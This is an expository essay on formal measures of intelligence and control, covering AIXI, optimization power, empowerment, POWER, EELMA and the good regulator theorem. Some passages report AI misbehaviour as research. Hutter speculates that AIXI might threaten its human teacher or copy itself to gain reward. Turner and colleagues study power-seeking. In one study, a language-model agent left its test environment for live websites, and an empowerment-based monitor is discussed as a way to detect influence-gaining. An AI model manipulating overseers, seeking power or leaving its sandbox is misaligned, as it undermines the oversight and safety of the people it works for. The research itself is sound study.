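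Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because *K* is incomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to favor simple ones.

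### AIXI and the prediction inside it

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000. It repeats four steps:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and weights shorter programs more heavily, as Solomonoff's predictor does. These programs take the agent's actions as an input, so they predict what would follow from each action.
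2. It works out the average total reward it could expect from each course of action, up to the end of its lifetime. Later actions can depend on later observations, so at each future step it averages over what it might see and then picks the best response.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan.
4. It receives a new observation and reward, discards every program that predicted something else, and starts again.

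Hutter condenses all this into one line:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)).

The last sum is the prediction. It adds the weights of all programs *q* that fit the agent's history and a possible future, where ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q*. The bracket contains the rewards from the present step *k* to the final step *m*. The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs represent the planning, in which AIXI picks the best action, averages over what might follow, picks the best next action, and so on.

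*Universal Intelligence* uses a playground example to show why planning matters. An agent at the bottom of a slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on its next turn and earns 16 times what it would have earned by resting on that turn. Rewards halve each turn, but climbing and sliding still earn more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs, even if it perfectly predicts the result of every move.

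AIXI is incomputable, like Solomonoff's predictor, but researchers have built rough approximations. The most successful one that Hutter describes, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines a prediction method from data compression with a search through possible futures. By 2011 it had learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It seems to be the kind of counterexample Sutton suspected, though only in very small environments.

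On this account, achieving goals involves prediction. AIXI's planner would have nothing to average over without Solomonoff's mixture. The coin game is purely a prediction task because the player's guess doesn't affect the coins, and the universal intelligence measure covers countless environments like it.

But the measure doesn't require an agent to predict anything for its own sake. In a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, an agent that understands nothing still gets a perfect score. An agent could even score almost as well as AIXI by looking up AIXI's early moves in a table, which exists in principle, though nobody has a method for filling it in.

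### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a simpler measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worst. The score is

−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ number of possible outcomes).

An agent that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes scores two bits, and one that reaches an outcome in the top 1/1,024 scores ten. The score uses the same formula as information. It is the number of bits an observer would gain from learning that an outcome at least this good had happened without anyone trying to bring it about.

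The number therefore depends on what would have happened if nobody had tried. When some outcomes are more likely than others, the fraction in the formula becomes the probability of doing at least this well by default. Suppose an unheated room would be within a degree of 20 for half of all hours in a mild town, but for only one hour in 1,024 in a cold town. A thermostat that keeps the room at 20 achieves one bit in the mild town and ten in the cold one, though the device and its rule are the same. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, thinks finding the right baseline is essentially the whole problem.

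The score also depends on the goal the observer assumes. If someone tosses a coin 30 times, any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a billion. An observer who decides afterwards that this exact sequence was the goal can credit the coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard is that assuming a goal should shorten the description of what the system does next by more than the length of the goal's own description. "This coin wants heads" is no shorter than "this coin always comes up heads", so the goal is unnecessary. Because the safeguard is a test of compression, this definition also depends on prediction, in this case the observer's ability to predict the agent.

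Even with an agreed goal, the score is a poor measure of difficulty. In another example from the discussion of the 2023 review, one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press. Someone whose greatest wish is to watch television at home can also get an enormous score by staying in.

Rankings also ignore how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers including the value of outcomes, measured from the worst possible one. But then adding a catastrophe with zero probability to the list of outcomes could make the score arbitrarily low. The review ends without a satisfactory solution.

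A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also help people bring about unlikely outcomes. The measure alone doesn't distinguish them. An heir who pays someone else to solve a problem can score as many bits as the person who solves it, so the score reflects available influence as well as goal achievement. Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning success in many areas relative to the resources used. MIRI's definition also divides by resources, but this requires a common unit for money, time and computing power.

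### How a good predictor can act badly

Universal intelligence and AIXI both depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for prediction, since changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors to Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such limit holds for AIXI. The language determines AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to possible worlds before it has seen anything, and a bad prior can permanently ruin its behaviour.

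AIXI might have two levers to choose from, with rewards from 0 to 1. The left lever would give 0.1 on average and the right one 0.9. Leike and Hutter's method can produce a language in which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent pulls the left lever, but gives zero reward forever once it pulls the right. They call this permanent zero "hell" and the resulting weights a "dogmatic prior".

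Suppose the hell world has 99% of the weight. AIXI then expects at most 0.01 from pulling the right lever, because it gives itself only a 1% chance of escaping hell and no reward is higher than 1. It expects about 0.1 from the left lever, so it pulls that one forever.

More experience doesn't help, because the hell world and the normal world produce exactly the same observations as long as AIXI pulls the left lever. What it sees therefore can't change their relative weights. It would try the right lever only if the left one came to give almost no reward, because it would then have little to lose.

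Meanwhile, AIXI may be predicting extremely well. Its estimate of the rewards from its own policy converges to the truth, and it learns to predict the parts of the environment that it sees. A diner who believes that everything on the menu except the soup is poisonous, and so orders soup every day, may predict the taste of every meal perfectly without ever discovering that the belief is false. A log score cannot reveal the problem either, because it depends only on the probabilities the agent gave to what it then observed, and the false belief is about something the agent never tries.

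Leike and Hutter also describe a task in which AIXI earns a reward each time it correctly announces the next bit of a sequence. With a dogmatic prior, it may follow a rule that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. It could have learned the whole pattern and still announce wrong bits, because it expects hell if it breaks the rule. This expectation keeps AIXI following the rule unless it values only its next reward, since hell would come later.

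These results undermine universal intelligence as an objective measure. AIXI with a bad enough prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on someone else's version of the measure. Any policy that a computer can run, including doing nothing, scores nearly the maximum under some choice of language. In 2012 Hutter called AIXI optimal partly because no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true of every policy, because some environment rewards exactly what that policy does and punishes anything else.

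Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the languages in these proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one that a defender could use to exclude them. Ruling out languages that can't easily imitate an ordinary language wouldn't be enough, because in a case like that of the two levers, the bad language needs only about seven extra bits to run any program written in the ordinary one.

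A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually pull the right lever and discover the reward. But if an action really led to hell, the agent would discover that by trying it too. Leike and Hutter describe another exploring agent that eventually does well whatever the language, but only by taking actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The difficulty largely disappears in environments where an agent can recover from any mistake, provided that it looks further and further ahead.

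### What the view implies about risk

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a more intelligent system is by definition better at achieving its goals, so it matters a great deal what those goals are. Hutter considered what might happen if engineers put AIXI in a robot and released it into society, with rewards that came partly from a human teacher. He thought it would probably improve itself, and copy itself if it believed copies would be useful. He also said it might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. These are informal guesses, and Hutter calls the subject essentially unexplored, but the reasoning is clear, because AIXI aims only to increase its reward and threatening the teacher may do that as effectively as doing the job.

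Leike and Hutter show, however, that AIXI with a different prior might do nothing at all. A system can therefore accurately model everything it has seen and still pursue its goals incompetently. Such a system isn't necessarily safe either, because the rule that a dogmatic prior locks in could be harmful.

The view is weakest where a system is very good at one narrow goal. A chess engine reaches winning positions that random moves would almost never reach, so it has a lot of optimization power over the board but none over anything else. McCarthy observed that chess programs reached grandmaster level with limited intellectual mechanisms by substituting large amounts of computation for understanding. He compared the competition to build stronger programs to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

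Universal intelligence avoids overrating chess engines by giving every specialist a low score. A program that could only break into the control systems of power stations would score about as low as Deep Blue, but would be far more dangerous. The measure weights tasks by simplicity, whereas Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability selects tasks by how much power they bring, which is more useful for judging risk.

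Low scores can also mislead because, as Leike and Hutter point out, getting the lowest possible score on universal intelligence is as hard as getting the highest. An agent has to understand its environment extremely well to consistently avoid reward, and reversing the sign of the lowest-scoring agent's goal would make it AIXI. A tester who assumed that this agent was trying to earn rewards would conclude that it was the least capable agent possible.

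## Control as the range of futures open to a system

A score for achieving goals depends on which goals an observer assumes. Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring how many different futures a system could bring about, whatever its goals. This is available influence, or control as a position. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no wine to open, and they don't decide this by imagining the rest of their lives with and without it. They would also rather be rich than poor, and free than imprisoned. In each case they prefer the state that leaves them more options.

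### How much an action can convey

Information theory offers a way to count an agent's options by treating the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it by observing what happens. Its influence is the maximum amount of information the channel can carry.

Suppose a lever has two positions, and a lamp is either on or off a moment after someone sets it. The uncertainty about the lamp is its entropy,

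H(Y) = −Σ p(*y*) · log₂ p(*y*),

where the sum is over the possible outcomes *y* and p(*y*) is the probability of each. It is the average number of bits an observer gains by looking at the lamp. H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the observer knows the lever's position, X. The mutual information between lever and lamp is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If the lever always works and its operator uses the two positions equally often, the lamp has one bit of entropy. None remains once the position is known, so the mutual information is one bit. If the operator leaves the lever up all day, the lamp never changes and the mutual information is zero, although the lever works as well as before. To find out what the lever could do, one has to take the largest mutual information that any way of using it would give. This is the channel capacity:

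C = max I(X; Y), over all probability distributions for X.

Now suppose the lever misfires a quarter of the time, doing the opposite of what it should. The operator still does best by using both positions equally, and the lamp still has one bit of entropy. But someone who knows the lever's position now has 0.81 bits of uncertainty left about the lamp, so the capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.19. The operator would need more than five pulls, on average, for each bit sent reliably. The capacity is zero if the lever misfires half the time, but a full bit if it misfires every time, because the operator can then allow for the reversal.

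Mutual information alone doesn't show what causes what. If a man takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, his umbrella and the rain have a lot of mutual information, but he doesn't influence the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore define influence by intervention, which means setting the action independently of anything else that might affect the outcome. If the man tossed a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, the link with the rain would disappear.

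### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity from its actions to its later observations. For *n* steps from a state *s*, it is

𝔈ₙ(*s*) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O | *s*),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the next *n* actions and O is the observation that follows them. The maximum is over all probability distributions for the sequence of actions.

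In a world without chance, every sequence of actions has one result. The maximum then comes from making all reachable results equally likely, and empowerment is log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

An agent on a grid that can move north, south, east or west or stay put has 25 possible sequences of two actions. Many of them end in the same cell. For example, going north then east leads to the same cell as going east then north. From an open cell, the agent can reach 13 cells in two steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner, where moving into a wall leaves it in place, it can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. In a 100-cell maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the worst dead end to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) at the best junction.

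The agent must also be able to observe the difference it makes. In another of their examples, the grid contains a box that the agent can push. The agent's empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places, but only if the agent can see it. This requirement is reasonable in a theory of what motivates an animal but awkward in a measure of danger. A factory's control system that could poison a river would have no empowerment over the river unless it had a sensor there. To measure risk, it would be better to replace the agent's observation with the full state of the world, though this is rarely possible outside a simulation.

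Empowerment also depends on the number of steps. With one step, an agent in the middle of a tiny room has the same empowerment as one in an open field. With 100 steps, the agent in the maze could reach any cell from any other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

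### A drive without a goal

Klyubin and colleagues wanted to explain how an animal or a robot could behave sensibly without a specific task. Evolution provides feedback too rarely to teach an animal the right response to every situation. But it can give the animal cruder signals that usually correlate with survival, such as pain, which makes it move away from a fire without thinking about death. Salge and colleagues suggest that a preference for keeping options open could be another such signal.

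Empowerment suits this role because an agent can calculate it from knowledge of its immediate surroundings, without any outside reward. It also applies to any kind of body or environment, so the same formula covers money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium. Simulated agents that move towards states of higher empowerment have learned to balance a pole and find the central places in mazes. They also avoid dying, because a dead agent has zero empowerment, even though nobody has given them survival as a goal.

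The evidence that real animals act to maximise their empowerment is weak, and Salge and colleagues say that none of the work so far is conclusive. Maximising empowerment can also keep an agent from reaching a goal, because the agent won't go down a dead end even if the goal is there.

An agent with this drive would also be power-seeking by design, since it chooses actions in order to gain or keep influence. When several such agents share an environment, one can sometimes gain only at another's expense, but in other cases they all end up with high empowerment. Some researchers have instead built agents that try to increase a human's empowerment, and these tend to be helpful.

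### Larger worlds

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five possible moves at each step, there are 3,125 sequences over five steps and about 95 trillion over twenty. If chance affects the results, counting end states isn't enough, and the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every sequence the same probability, then repeatedly raises the probability of sequences with distinctive results and lowers that of the rest until the mutual information stops increasing.

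One shortcut is to consider all short action sequences, keep the few that contribute most to empowerment, and extend only those. For large or continuous worlds, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) recommends either estimating a lower bound on the mutual information or learning a model of how the world responds and calculating from that. In practice, measuring a system's available influence requires good predictions of what its actions would do. The system itself may not need to make these predictions, since an outside observer can.

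### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, tried to connect keeping options open to physics. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states from which it has more possible futures:

F(*x*) = T · ∇S(*x*).

Here S(*x*) is the entropy of all the paths the system might take from state *x* over a fixed period, ∇S(*x*) is the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. In their simulations, a pendulum hanging from a sliding pivot swung up and stayed upright. Hewitt (2013) reported in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* that the pendulum has a greater variety of possible motions from the upright position. Other simulations produced behaviour resembling tool use and social cooperation. The two researchers suggested that they had found a possible physical basis for intelligent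 behaviour.

The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the force should often be zero. If time moves in discrete steps, the entropy of a random path is the sum of the randomness added at each step. If the randomness is the same everywhere, as Kappen says it is in the published examples, the sum is the same wherever the path begins. Entropy then does not rise in any direction, so there is no force. Kappen allowed that the tool and cooperation examples might escape the objection if part of the system was hidden, but he did not extend this exception to the pendulum or a simpler example of a particle in a box.

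The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were sceptical of the scale of the claims. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) came to understand their scepticism, and thought Wissner-Gross was trying to go much too far too quickly.

Counting possible futures also fails to distinguish control from exposure to chance. A leaf in a gale has many possible futures but can't choose between them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) describes a corrected measure in which the agent chooses its first action and only the variation it can control counts. This measure is a form of empowerment, and it gives the leaf a score of zero.

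### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, needed a definition of power to prove the theorems their title refers to. They defined it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Each goal is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state, and the definition averages over many of them:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

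V\*(*s*, γ) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect starting from state *s*. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets it whatever it does. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent faces *n* doors, each leading to a room it can never leave, and each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An optimal agent picks the room with the highest reward. Its POWER is the average of that highest reward, *n*/(*n* + 1), and its empowerment is log₂ *n*.

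| Rooms | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 |

An agent with only one door has no influence but still has a POWER of 0.5, because the reward in its one room is 0.5 on average. Doubling the number of rooms always adds one bit of empowerment but eventually adds almost nothing to POWER, since the best of 200 random rooms is hardly better than the best of 100.

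Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the options are. A switch that launches a missile gives at most one bit of empowerment, while a machine that can paint a wall in any of 1,024 colours gives ten. A compression score has the same fault, because it weights all bits equally. POWER can avoid this if an observer chooses goals in which the missile matters more than the paint, but the result then depends on that choice. If every chosen goal were for the agent to be off, Turner and colleagues' definition would give the most POWER to an agent that was already off.

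They also give examples in which empowerment is an inaccurate measure of an agent's control even when all the options matter equally. In one, the measured empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. For instance, an agent that repeatedly chose between two rooms and then had to return to the same corridor would have one bit of empowerment over one step, none over two and one over three, so its empowerment would not settle on a long-run value.

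Their other example involves choices made along the way. Suppose a town has two cafés for lunch and two restaurants for dinner, and one-way streets connect each café to a different restaurant. A visitor can reach either café by lunchtime and either restaurant by dinnertime, so their empowerment is one bit at both times. If the town opened more streets so that both restaurants were accessible from both cafés, the visitor could choose lunch and dinner separately. Their empowerment wouldn't change, because it counts only the places they could be at a given time. But if each meal were worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the best plan would be worth an average of 0.67 per meal instead of 0.62. POWER reflects this improvement. Turner and colleagues accept that counting whole paths could repair empowerment.

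### The same position in different hands

A novice and a grandmaster who take over the same chess position have the same legal moves, and so the same empowerment. The definition takes the maximum over everything an agent could do, regardless of what it would do. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) quote Philippe Capdepuy's earlier remark that "the actual controller of the agent is not considered." POWER has the same limitation, because it assumes an optimal agent.

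A physical fault, such as a loose wheel that sends a robot the wrong way a quarter of the time, lowers empowerment because it weakens the link between the robot's actions and their results. But a robot with good wheels has the same empowerment whether its policy is good or terrible. Likewise, an inept heir to a fortune has as much empowerment as a gifted organiser would have with the same money.

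Defenders can accept this. Takahashi and Hayashi treat empowerment as a property of a body in an environment and say it is "not meant to score a particular controller". That is an advantage for some questions about risk. A developer deciding whether to give a model the password to a power station's control system needs to know what anyone with the password could do, especially if the model may improve later.

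Another reply is that an agent can act only on its own estimate of its empowerment, which depends on its world model. Suppose half the light switches in a building have normal wiring and half have reversed wiring. If an agent can't tell which is which, the light comes on half the time whatever it does with the switch, so by its own estimate it has no influence over the light. An agent that knows the wiring has one bit of empowerment. An agent that guesses the wiring correctly three times in four has 0.19 bits, the same as if the switch itself did the opposite of what was intended one time in four. Salge and colleagues cite a general proof that knowing more about the state of the world never reduces an agent's average empowerment.

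This makes knowledge part of control but still leaves out much of what people mean by skill. An agent's estimate may be too high because its world model is wrong. Even with a perfect world model, an agent may choose badly, like the playground agent that looked only one step ahead.

Turner and colleagues offer a more complete fix. They note that anyone who buys a lottery ticket could have picked the winning numbers, but it would be odd to say that every buyer had the power to win. Their definition replaces the optimal agent with one that follows the best policy it knows for each goal. They apply it to an environment with five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it learns to reach the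 three easy end states, and to 5/6 if it learns to reach all five.

This version does distinguish the novice from the grandmaster, but using it requires specifying how the agent would behave under every goal. It then measures goal achievement averaged over many goals, much as universal intelligence does, but within a single environment.

### Energy and plasticity

Several recent proposals use empowerment alongside a measure of learning, rather than as a complete account of intelligence. Takahashi and Hayashi, who have also argued that AIXI maximises a form of empowerment, propose two scores based on energy use. One is the amount an agent learns about the structure of its environment per joule, and the other is its empowerment per joule:

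η = max I(A; O) / E[*c*(A)],

where *c*(A) is the energy cost of a sequence of actions. The scores depend heavily on which costs one includes, such as the energy a robot uses when idle, so they make sense only for comparisons under the same rules. The only worked example concerns learning. A language model with 1 billion parameters could compress a billion tokens of text into about 450 million fewer bits than a model with 410 million parameters, but training it took about 4.4 billion more joules. This is a gain of roughly a tenth of a bit per joule. The corresponding figure for a real agent's empowerment has yet to appear.

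Abel and colleagues pair empowerment with plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations can influence its actions. They use directed information, a form of mutual information that counts only the influence of earlier events on later ones, to allow for agents that react as they go. An agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. For example, if Alice and Bob play poker and each observes the other's actions, Alice's influence over Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

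They also prove that an agent can't maximise both empowerment and plasticity at once, because their sum over any given period has an upper limit, set by the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light comes on at random, so the mouse can only react to it. At the other end, the lever always works, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. In the rooms between, the more influence the mouse has over the light, the less it learns from it.

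An agent can react strongly to what it sees without understanding it, so plasticity isn't the same as skill at prediction. But the result suggests that an agent must sometimes give up some control over its environment to learn from it. The limit applies only within a single period, so an agent could watch first and take control later.

The Artificial Agency Program, Csaky's research agenda, would reward an agent for improving its predictions, penalize it for using energy, computing and memory, and track its empowerment and plasticity. Csaky conjectures that prediction and control usually improve together. Evidence against this conjecture would include agents getting better at predicting without gaining control on important tasks, or gaining control by exploiting some quirk of the environment that made them worse at predicting.

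### Estimating the empowerment of language models

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) applied the idea to AI agents that browse websites and use software tools. They wanted a test of ability that didn't require people to write and score thousands of tasks.

The researchers dropped the maximum from the definition. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and the states that follow, averaged over the states it visits. It therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as its position. An agent that always did the same thing in the same state would score zero, however well it chose, because an observer who knew the state could already predict the action. The researchers avoided this by giving the agents many different goals, though the calculation does not take into account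 the goals or whether the agents achieved them.

Text complicates the measurement because different words can describe the same state, as in "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". The EELMA method handles this by converting each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then trains one network to pick out the true later observation from decoys using only the current observation, and a second to do so using the agent's action as well. The second network's advantage is an estimate of how much information the action carried, so EELMA in effect measures control by how much an agent's action helps someone else predict what comes next.

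The researchers first tested the method on two small games, moving around a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the true values directly. The estimates for different states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. Agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

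The results were less consistent in realistic settings. The team tested four models, all now well behind the best, on WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. In three of its four areas, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward. In the fourth, online shopping, the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all four areas the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited, did even worse.

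The reward in this comparison was higher for agents that finished quickly. OpenAI's o3 completed 99 of 655 tasks and its older model GPT-4o completed 92, yet GPT-4o had the higher effective empowerment in all four areas. The measure seems to have favoured agents that moved through the sites efficiently over those that eventually got the right answer.

On a customer-service benchmark, EELMA's estimates of influence rose with model size, as expected, for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on airline tasks (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits). On retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, the order reversed. The smaller models invented varied invalid commands and got varied error messages back, which EELMA counted as influence.

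In another anomaly, more interesting for safety, a Qwen model did badly on WebArena's Reddit tasks but had fairly high effective empowerment. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a case where the measure fails to predict task success. For someone looking for dangerous behaviour, it is closer to a success for the measure, because they would want to find an agent that leaves its test environment, and a score for completed tasks would have shown only a weak model.

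They also tested whether the method could detect an agent gaining access. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't.) Most of the reliable difference came from the password, since a correct username is useless without it.

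Nobody had specified to EELMA that logging in was important, so a monitor based on it might detect an agent gaining influence in ways its developers hadn't thought to list. It couldn't show whether the agent was seeking power, because this task required the agent to log in. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe and do. An agent that persuaded an administrator to change a setting the following week could gain a lot of influence without raising its score.

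## Can a strong controller be a weak predictor?

How much influence a system has is a separate question from whether it must be able to predict in order to use that influence well. More than fifty years ago, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, thought they had answered the second question. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that good control requires a model of whatever is being controlled.

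A regulator is a controller that keeps something steady, as the body does with its temperature. Conant and Ashby argued that a regulator must model the system it regulates, which engineers had regarded as only one design option among many. Their reason was that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning that the parts of one correspond to the parts of the other. Their paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* extends the conclusion to the brain, arguing that it must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to keep its owner alive efficiently, but the proof supports much less than this.

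### What the good regulator theorem proves

In the theorem's set-up, a disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. The best regulator leaves as little entropy in the outcome as possible. Choosing at random between two responses to the same disturbance only adds uncertainty if they lead to different outcomes, and is needlessly complicated if they lead to the same one. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to a given disturbance in the same way.

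*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) says that the theorem establishes no more than that. Conant and Ashby interpret the resulting table of disturbances and responses as a model of the system, but every response in the table could be the same. For example, a driver who always keeps a foot on the brake holds the car's speed steady at zero without needing to know anything about the slope, the wind or the traffic.

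Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", although its title refers to every good regulator. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, mentions criticism of the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". Control theorists have a more exact result, the internal model principle, under which a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a device that completely cancels a 50-hertz hum, however loud, must contain something that oscillates at 50 hertz. The classical version applies only to linear systems, whose response is proportional to their input, and Ruffini notes that versions for other systems need extra assumptions.

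Virgo and colleagues keep the slogan true by changing what it means to have a model. Their observer starts with a list of pairs, each made up of an internal state of the agent and a state of the environment, from which things will stay within acceptable limits forever. When the agent is in a given internal state, the observer credits it with believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state. They prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility a careful reasoner would have kept. Every good regulator then has a model, but the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent.

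The model can also be trivial. The theorem covers a detective whose beliefs follow the evidence as she eliminates suspects, but it also covers a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. The theorem therefore cannot show that a controller knows anything in the ordinary sense.

It is hard to tell whether control requires prediction, partly because researchers use the word "model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. To settle the question, researchers need either a stricter definition or a way to measure knowledge without referring to models.

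### How far observation limits control

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd measured knowledge and control in the same unit. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they treat control as removing entropy, or uncertainty, from a system. A closed-loop controller observes the system before it acts, and an open-loop controller acts blindly. They proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

Here ΔH(closed) is the entropy a controller removes with the help of observation, and ΔH(open) is the most it could remove without observation. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is the number of bits the controller has observed. Each bit of observation therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

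Suppose a switch inside a box is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller has to turn it off but can only flip it. Flipping it blindly leaves both positions equally likely. Suppose the controller also has a sensor that is right 90% of the time, and flips the switch whenever the sensor reads "on". The switch then ends up off 90% of the time, which reduces its entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, the same amount of information the sensor provided, so it does as well as the limit allows.

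The result changes if the controller has a reset button that turns the switch off whatever its position, because the controller can then remove the whole bit without a sensor.

| Sensor accuracy | Bits observed | Bits removed by flipping | Bits removed by resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A powerful enough actuator, the part of a controller that acts, can replace knowledge. A gardener who fears frost can follow the forecast and cover the plants on the right nights, or heat a greenhouse all winter. Heating the greenhouse requires no forecast but uses a lot more fuel. Touchette and Lloyd point out another drawback of such blind control: the entropy it removes from the system must reappear in the controller or its surroundings.

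Ruffini tries to show that good regulators usually share information with the world they regulate. Suppose that switching a regulator on makes the world's output more compressible by some number of bits. Given a prior that favours short programs, the regulator and the world then probably have about that many bits in common. But this is only probable, so there can be exceptions. For example, a program that only presses a reset button is very short, so it can share only a few bits with any world, however much disorder it removes.

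Touchette and Lloyd's limit applies to a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar results on physical entropy for repeated actions, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes an extension to a broader class of cost functions, for controllers whose goal is more than low entropy. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains that the "blind" term is the most entropy that blind action could remove from any starting distribution, which may be more than it could remove from the actual one.

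A controller that acts once and gets its result immediately may need to know the current state of its environment, but it has little use for a forecast of the distant future. Forecasting matters more when an action is worth taking only because of what it makes possible later.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Some researchers have thought that even flexible, far-sighted behaviour doesn't require a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an internal one. Engineers have since built many capable "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without being explicitly trained to predict how the world will respond. Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently general agent has learned to predict this anyway.

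In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states and the agent always sees the current one. The agent has at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities with limited error.

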